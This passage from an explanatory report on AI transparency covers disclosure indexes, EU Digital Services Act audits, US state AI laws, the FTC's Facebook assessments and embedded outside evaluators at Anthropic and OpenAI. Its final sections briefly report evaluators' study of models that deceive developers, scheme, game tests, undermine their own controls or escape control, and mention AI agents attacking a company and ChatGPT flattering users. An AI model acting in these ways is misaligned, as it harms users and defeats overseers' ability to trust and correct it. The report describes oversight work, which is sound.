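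The index's own definitions have also changed. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues made the test harder. They kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported the drop as a deterioration.

The drop in companies' willingness to take part is better evidence of declining openness. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers had to gather its information themselves.

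The index also shows a weakness in system cards. Only four of the 13 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, tested their models' risks before release and published the results when the models came out. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, so anyone who doubts another company's refusal score has to build a new test.

### The record of the platforms

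Compulsory reports can still be inaccurate. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force since 2018, required large social networks to publish how many complaints they received about illegal content and how they responded. Facebook's first report listed 1,704 complaints in six months. Clifford Chance's *Facebook issued with 2 million euro fine* (2019) notes that Facebook had more than 32 million active users in Germany at the time.

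The number was low because Facebook counted only the complaints that arrived through a special form for the German law. *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (Drabiniok, 2019) explains that Facebook had both this form and an ordinary button for flagging posts that broke its own rules. The form was hard to find, so many people used the button to report illegal posts.

The Federal Office of Justice found the report incomplete, partly by comparing it with Facebook's other enforcement figures, and in July 2019 fined the company €2 million out of a possible €5 million. Facebook replied that it had complied with the law and that parts of the law "lacked clarity", according to Business Recorder. Both sides had a point, since the figure may have been a correct count of the forms but was a very bad guide to how many Germans had complained.

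The case is one of the few in which a regulator punished a company over the quality of a transparency report. The regulator could do so because the law specified what the report had to contain and allowed fines. AI companies' voluntary reports have no legally required contents, so there is no set standard for judging one incomplete, and no regulator has a similar power to fine companies for omissions. A misleading report might still break consumer protection law.

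The EU later tried to solve the problem by requiring much more detail. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database, giving the reason and whether automation was involved. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, from September 2023, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports.

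A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. This was partly because the database's categories did not always fit what the platforms had to report. Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, reached a similar conclusion from 131 million records submitted in November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but thought the database gave platforms too much discretion in describing their decisions.

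Both studies cover the database's early months, when companies were still learning to use it. The studies also support the case for the database, because researchers found the errors by comparing other documents with the individual records that platforms had to publish in a common format. They could not have checked a single figure for bans this way.

### What the new AI laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to require safety disclosures from the developers of the most powerful AI models. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes those assessments and describes the role of any outside evaluators. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and face penalties of up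 to $1 million per violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying causes include a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. If a company quietly loosened its chatbot's rules on self-harm and many users came to harm in separate incidents, the change would probably not meet this definition.

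The law covers ordinary content rules only briefly. The report on each new model has to state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A link to the usage policy might well be enough. Companies don't have to publish enforcement figures or explain later changes to the restrictions, but they do have to publish and justify any material change to their catastrophic risk framework within 30 days. A legislature could apply the same requirement to usage policies and model specifications without much redrafting.

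New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same scope as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought the two laws close together. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and have only 72 hours to report an incident. Like California's law, the act does not require statistics on bans, refusals or mistakes.

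The EU's AI Act covers more companies, but most of what they write under it goes to regulators and business customers. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply. Those that sign agree to write technical documentation that includes the model's usage policy, and they must keep old versions for ten years. An official investigating drift could request those versions. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but the public gets only what they choose to release.

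For the most powerful models, the code also requires companies to assess four severe risks, including harmful manipulation. This risk is closer to everyday conversation than anything in the American laws, and might cover a chatbot that systematically deceived its users. Companies must publish summaries of their safety documents where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Wan and colleagues judged that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, apart from a summary of their training data.

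A narrower Californian law, Senate Bill 243, is closer to the cases in this reference. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. A count of referrals has the same defect as a count of bans, because it could fall if fewer users were in danger or if the chatbot missed more of them.

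### The free speech objection

American legislators have a legal reason to avoid ordinary content rules. In 2022 California passed Assembly Bill 587, which required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on their moderation. The companies had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to describe their policies on each and give figures on the posts they had flagged.

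X sued, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak on controversial subjects and wanted to pressure platforms into removing lawful posts. California replied that it was only asking companies to describe what they already did. A federal district court sided with the state, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024.

The appeals judges held that a company required to report what it considers hate speech is expressing an opinion on a political dispute, not making an ordinary commercial disclosure like a list of ingredients on a food packet. The state therefore had to show that its law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the judges thought it would probably fail. They suggested that a state might instead ask whether a company moderated certain categories, without making it define them in public. In February 2025 California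 settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

The objection is serious. An attorney general who dislikes a company's definition of disinformation could use the reports to put pressure on the company, which might change its rules to avoid further trouble. That would also be drift, caused by the government. But the ruling also makes it harder to require companies to report a stable definition and figures based on it, which would reveal drift.

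The decision left in place the part of the law that requires platforms to post their terms of service, so some disclosure can still be required. It binds only the federal courts in nine western states, though these include California, where most leading AI companies are based. A law that made a company publish changes to its own rules in its own words would be easier to defend than one that supplied a list of political categories. Nobody knows how far the courts will extend the reasoning to AI. xAI has already challenged another Californian law on free speech grounds. That law requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

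### Government requests to change answers

The transparency reports cover one kind of government pressure, demands for data about users. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. These demands don't change what a chatbot tells anyone. A government could also ask a company to make its model avoid a subject or favour an official account of events, but there are almost no figures on requests like these.

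In 2026 the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). It asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts to AI chatbots or the chatbots' replies, and whether they had asked companies to produce or suppress particular information or opinions.

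Fifteen agencies replied formally, and none supplied the data. Every agency in Brazil and Germany, most of those in India, and Britain's Home Office and communications regulator said they had no such information or no relevant policy. Another British department said answering would cost too much. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding any information, citing national security among other reasons. India's Election Commission refused, citing commercial confidence and trade secrets.

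Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, concludes that the public is largely uninformed. That seems right, but the replies are not evidence of secret pressure. Many of the agencies may never have contacted an AI company, and others could have done so by telephone or in meetings that left no searchable record. The Election Commission's answer gives the most reason to suspect that documents exist, because it claimed they contained trade secrets, but officials sometimes cite exemptions without checking whether there are any documents.

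Social media companies' reports have had the same gap. When a government flags a post that breaks a platform's own rules, the platform can remove it under those rules and may not count the removal among the government's legal demands. The Oversight Board asked Meta to count such requests separately. Meta pointed to its reports for the EU and Türkiye and to selected case studies, and marked this recommendation "complete" too, although users in most other countries still have no such count.

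A government could shape a chatbot's answers in a similar way by persuading the company that some of them break its existing misinformation policy. The written policy would stay the same, and the company could truthfully say it had received no legal order. OpenAI's published policy on government requests to restrict content includes human rights among the factors the company considers. It allows the company to tell users about a request but does not commit it to doing so.

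AI companies could list these requests alongside the demands for user data, giving the country, the subject and whether the company agreed. Neither OpenAI's main transparency page nor Anthropic's has such a list.

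## What have legally required audits achieved?

People outside an AI company usually can't compare its transparency report with the records behind it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to let an outside auditor do this every year. The privacy assessments of Facebook that began in 2013 and New York City's law on hiring software are useful American comparisons.

### How the European audits work

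Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the rules that protect the auditor's independence. An auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. An auditor that promises confidentiality gets access to the company's data and premises.

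The auditor gives a separate opinion on each legal duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it lacks the evidence for an opinion, it has to explain why. Any opinion other than positive comes with recommendations, and the company has a month to answer them in an implementation report. It can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons. The public sees the audit report and the implementation report some months later, often with redactions.

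Some of the duties directly concern content policy drift. A platform must tell users about significant changes to its rules and apply those rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. It must also assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. But a company can loosen a rule and still pass the audit if it announces the change, considers the risks and applies the new version evenly.

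### The results so far

Companies published the first 19 audits in late 2024 and another 23 a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG is a big accounting firm that audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

By KPMG's count, the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72 to 79 percent between the first and second rounds, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. Yet 19 of the 23 companies in the second round received a negative opinion overall, because a single failed duty is enough for that. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive result. Overall verdicts are therefore a poor guide to progress, and they are also hard to count. An earlier KPMG article counted 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first round, while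 its later analysis gives 84 percent, which would be 16.

The opinions on particular duties are more informative, and they did not all improve.

| Duty | Negative opinions, first round | Negative opinions, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 15% | 43% |
| Process those reports promptly and fairly | 36% | 14% |
| Give users a reason when restricting their posts | 26% | 5% |
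| Give priority to reports from officially approved "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |
| Publish a complete basic transparency report | 31% | 22% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |

KPMG found that platforms had made short-term corrections to their handling of reports, but it found little evidence that these would last. The two rounds covered somewhat different companies, and auditors can change their standards for a negative opinion. Wikipedia passed on all 77 of its duties in the first round but had the highest share of negative opinions in the second, with the same auditor. Such a large decline in one year seems unlikely. KPMG's method may exaggerate the change, since it applied the auditor's opinion on a whole article of the law to every duty in that article.

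The audits uncovered errors that outsiders could not have found without access to the companies' data. Deloitte applied the fashion retailer Zalando's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its transparency report. Deloitte also found mistakes in Booking.com's count of government orders concerning illegal products. It could not check LinkedIn's figures because the company had not adequately documented the systems behind its report. Zornetta concludes that transparency reports are unreliable even when the law requires them.

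In the second round of audits, no platform failed on the duty closest to enforcement drift, which is to apply its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. Of the auditors' opinions on this duty, 74 percent were positive and the rest were positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram passed in the same year that Meta's Oversight Board criticised Meta for enforcing its AI rules inconsistently. The Board examined particular posts, while the auditors mostly examined procedures, and a sound procedure can still often give the wrong result.

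The third round was still incomplete at the start of December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, failed the site on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument.

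### Duties without a verdict

Auditors often gave no opinion on the duties that mattered most. In Facebook's first audit, the accounting firm EY gave no opinion on 14 duties, including those on handling reports of illegal content, assessing systemic risks and giving researchers access to data. KPMG left out six for TikTok. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, was already investigating each company over the duties its auditor left out.

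The European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms, advises its members that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. An auditor who passes a company in that situation could soon be embarrassed or sued.

The lawyer Daniel Holznagel rejects this reasoning in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). He points out that nothing in Article 37 expressly lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY can't blame a lack of access. An auditor could report what it found and add that the Commission might know more, since nobody expects an auditor to have seen every document in a regulator's files.

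KPMG's percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since the three kinds of opinion add up to 100. This matters most for systemic risks. In the second round, opinions on the duty to reduce these risks were positive in 30 percent of cases, positive with comments in 43 percent and negative in 9 percent, while the auditor reached no conclusion in 17 percent.

### X changes its auditor

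In 2024, FTI showed that an auditor could give opinions on systemic risks even after the Commission had opened an investigation. It did so in its first-round audit of X and, by Zornetta's count, found X non-compliant with nine duties.

*Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI's audit of X, reports that X appeared to enforce its rules differently for accounts with large followings or "verified" status than for ordinary users. FTI recommended standard enforcement procedures. It also noted that X kept an archive of its old terms of service but did not give each version's start and end dates, which anyone tracing drift in the text would need.

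According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025), X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would interpret the law differently. X then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. BDO gave 51 of them a positive opinion, with or without comments. For another 14, nothing during the year had triggered X's procedures, so BDO checked only their design. It did not assess the remaining ten because of the Commission's investigation. X's overall result was negative, but BDO wrote that it would have been "positive with comments" without those ten.

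X's nine failures had disappeared from the statistics within a year. Some of the improvement may be real, but X had refused its first auditor's advice on systemic risks, and its second auditor did not assess that subject and worked to a different professional standard. Companies may change auditors, and some EU audit rules require it, so the switch doesn't prove that X changed auditors to get a more lenient opinion. Albert found that only one other company from the first round, the Chinese marketplace AliExpress, had switched.

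### What the Commission found

The Commission's own investigations offer a rough test of the audits.

| Company | First-round audit | Commission's findings |
|---|---|---|
| X | FTI failed it on nine duties but passed it on researchers' access to data | Fined €120 million for deceptive blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers |
| Facebook | EY gave no opinion on 14 duties | Preliminary findings in October 2025 of breaches over reports of illegal content, appeals and researchers' access |
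| TikTok | KPMG gave no opinion on six duties | Preliminary findings over its advertising archive and researchers' access; binding commitments on advertising |
| AliExpress | KPMG found 19 duties partly met and none failed, and gave no opinion on 19 more | Fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |

In December 2025, X received the first fine under the law (Pingen, 2025, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). All three breaches concerned duties that BDO had not assessed. KPMG had likewise not assessed the duties in the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok. Much of this overlap is inevitable, since the auditors avoided whatever the Commission was investigating, but it means that the audits added almost nothing where the Commission found the most serious problems.

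FTI's audit was tougher but also imperfect. It passed X on researchers' access to public data after reviewing the company's internal processes. But the Commission found that X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, set tight quotas and banned researchers from collecting data automatically. These failures accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to Tech Policy Press. A researcher who applied for access would have quickly run into the problem that FTI's review of internal processes missed.

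### Who decides what the law means

The Digital Services Act often uses words like "timely" and "frequently", which need definitions before an auditor can test compliance. In many of the first audits, the company being audited supplied those definitions. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. EY used the text of the law as its standard and added Facebook's own definitions where available. BDO's report likewise makes X responsible for interpretations and benchmarks.

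The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Holznagel found that Facebook defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, for which it would block the user in the country concerned for 24 hours. He calls this surprisingly lenient. An auditor who accepts such a definition is checking whether Facebook follows its own rule.

Large platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram did, but campaigners complained that the apps kept switching people back to the profiled feed. EY, Meta's auditor, did not object. After the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta in October 2025 to let Dutch users keep their choice. The campaigners and the court found the problem without special access.

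The auditors' caution is easier to defend here than their silence about duties under investigation. The law requires "reasonable assurance", which means an auditor must be confident enough to state that the company complies, not just that it found no sign of a violation. Before the first round, the accounting firms had warned that the EU's rules lacked benchmarks for reaching such a conclusion, whereas financial auditors have had decades to develop theirs. It is also not obvious that an accountant should decide what "frequently" means in European law. Still, an auditor could publish a provisional definition and let the Commission or a court correct it.

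Testing was also limited. EY wrote that it checked whether Facebook acknowledged reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and its receipt. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send many reports and measure the responses, as researchers did under Germany's Network Enforcement Act. The auditors may have done more testing than they described in their public audit reports.

EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, but that seems a better reason to examine them than to exclude them. Such a disclaimer seriously limits an audit of a social network, and at a chatbot company it could exclude most of the product.

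### ChatGPT comes under the law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission had added no more services to its list by mid-October, when Peers (2026) updated *Digital Services Act*, his summary of the law. The law can also cover a chatbot because it is built into a designated service, as Grok is on X.

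Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the audit duty applies to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. That is well above the threshold but only part of ChatGPT's audience. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT for hours may never trigger a web search, and it is unclear whether the auditor would have to consider that conversation. The Commission will probably have to define the boundary between search and chat.

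The first 19 companies published their first audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear around February 2028, and OpenAI will have released many new models by then.

The law has already made some companies write about AI risks. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 risk assessments cover users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people who are thinking about suicide. X acknowledged in its own assessment that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it focused mostly on images made elsewhere, even though Grok had flooded X with such images that year. An auditor who judged substance as well as procedure would ask why.

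### The assessments that passed Facebook

American regulators relied on company-paid reviewers years before the EU did. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. The settlement, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for two decades. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC.

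In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 from an article in *The Guardian*. In its next assessment, covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The heavily redacted public version did not mention Cambridge Analytica.

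PwC could reach that conclusion without anyone falsifying anything. The FTC's order required Facebook to design its own privacy controls and the assessor to certify that they worked. When Kogan collected the data, Facebook let apps gather information about a user's friends, so he did not have to bypass a control to collect it. Facebook's rules forbade him to pass the data on, but a control that makes developers accept the rules can work as designed even if some of them later break the rules. PwC was assessing the programme Facebook had described, which left this gap.

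Megan Gray, a lawyer affiliated with Stanford, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that these reviews should not be called audits, because an assessor could base its conclusions largely on statements by the company's management. Still, *The New York Times* reported in November 2018 that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether its phone-making partners followed its data policies. The FTC had that assessment for years, but the finding was blacked out in the public version.

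The FTC acted after journalists exposed the full scale of the affair in March 2018. In July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order that changed the assessments, in effect admitting that the old ones were flawed. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what management says. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

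The new arrangement produced a more critical assessment. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and cited them when proposing further restrictions, including a ban on profiting from minors' data. Meta called the proposal "a political stunt" and challenged the FTC in court. The redesign may have helped, because it fixed the specific weakness that Gray described, but one case can't prove it, since the new assessor may simply have been a stricter firm.

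### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, they have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the software's selection rate for each sex and ethnic group, then divides it by the highest group's rate. If the software picks 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, women score 0.8. The law sets no failing score, so an employer can publish a low score and keep using the software, although discrimination laws still apply.

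In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only software that plays a large enough part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, decided that it doesn't apply or never used such software.

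The city's consumer and worker protection department relies largely on complaints to enforce the law. It received two in the first two years, according to a review that the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published in December 2025. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

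Some people who do this work share the criticism. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law did not clearly define which software it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and that it left auditors, software vendors and employers to work out the details in ways that did not protect applicants.

### Standards, money and follow-up

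The three schemes differ in what they audit, but they leave many of the same decisions to the company.

| | Digital Services Act | Facebook's order before 2019 | New York's hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The law in general terms; companies often define the details | Facebook designed the controls | The city sets the calculation but no pass mark; employers decide whether the law applies |
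| Who pays | The platform | Facebook | Usually the employer or the software vendor |
| What the auditor examines | Documents, systems and some samples | Facebook's controls and management's statements | Selection rates by sex and ethnic group |
| Who follows up | The Commission | The FTC | A city department, mostly after complaints |

Companies have paid for audits that criticized them. X paid FTI for one critical report, and Pornhub has paid for two. Critics tend to focus on payment, with reason, but the power to replace the auditor may matter more, since an auditor that has seen X drop FTI knows a harsh opinion could lose it the client. The FTC's veto over Facebook's assessor reduces that pressure, although Facebook still pays.

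The choice of sample is a larger problem for content policies. An auditor would have to test a model's replies many times and in realistic conditions, including long conversations. Few of the European auditors appear to have tested platforms that way. A yearly test would also probably have missed the few days when ChatGPT flattered its users.

Follow-up has produced the firmest correction so far. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to end the breaches for which it was fined. X promised to improve its advertising archive, process researchers' applications faster and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. The Commission says an independent external audit will assess the changes. That auditor will have an easier job than FTI or BDO had,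 because it will have a specific list of promises to check and the regulator has already shown it will impose a fine.

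## What do outside evaluators examine inside AI companies?

European auditors inspect a platform once a year and report on what it has already done. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, would work in their offices for weeks or months and see models before release. In theory, these evaluators have access like an employee's. Most study whether AI systems could deceive their developers or escape human control, and hardly any examine what a chatbot tells a teenager about self-harm.

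### Four levels of assurance

Outside assessments differ greatly in how much confidence they deserve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them apart. The levels depend on how much access the auditor has, how long the assessment lasts and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, mainly of one system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. It was the highest level anyone had reached in practice by then. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

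AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, the auditor would verify continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose a company claims that its self-harm filter works the same way for every user. An AAL-1 auditor might test the filter in a setting the company provides and read the documentation. An AAL-2 auditor could also read internal records and question the engineers who maintain the filter. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had switched on a stricter filter for the audit.

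The levels measure confidence, not subject matter, so an auditor could reach AAL-2 without examining any content rules. Brundage and colleagues do want audits to also cover everyday harms, including addiction to AI. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they stand to gain from more demand for audits, but they also know better than most people how little the companies usually show.

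### How embedded evaluation began

Outside testing began before companies embedded evaluators. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined areas such as long-running autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. In early 2026, several companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, access to their best internal models and the models' written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

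An outside review can already find mistakes in a company's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer when summarising a staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version of its argument in response.

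In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that every leading company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, or whether models act as their developers intend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. OpenAI was under pressure because its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

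Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In the same article, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators make friends at staff drinks and then find it harder to criticize. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, which is difficult to arrange from a distance.

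Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five demands:

1. Evaluators should be independent. The company should not own them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on their findings.
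2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only specific interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not be able to punish an unflattering conclusion with a lawsuit or a loss of funding.
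5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The letter mentions AEF-1, a Forum standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, as an example of how to make such terms routine. It lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, among the early adopters.

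The Forum wants evaluators to cover incidents of real-world harm and "a range of priority risk areas", so its conditions could apply to content rules. But its supporters have tended to emphasise more severe risks. In *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), David Duvenaud, a signatory who used to lead an evaluation team at Anthropic, said that companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks.

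The American government became involved on 29 September, when leading companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence" (the administration's term for AI in general). They voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it won't be clear whether auditors will have to examine rules on self-harm or sexual content.

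### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an agreement under which the consulting firm Accenture will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

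Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That seems to breach the Forum's first condition, because Accenture has built part of its business on Claude and could lose a lot from a damaging finding about it. However, Accenture knows how ordinary companies use AI, which a specialist in catastrophic risks may not.

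The agreement with METR is closer to what the Forum asked for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

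METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has had early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

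Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms of its access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

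OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Under one of the terms, Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. OpenAI's council of outside experts on mental health has no known arrangement of this kind.

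Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a condition Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

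METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. In the second, it would test the systems that monitor models. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

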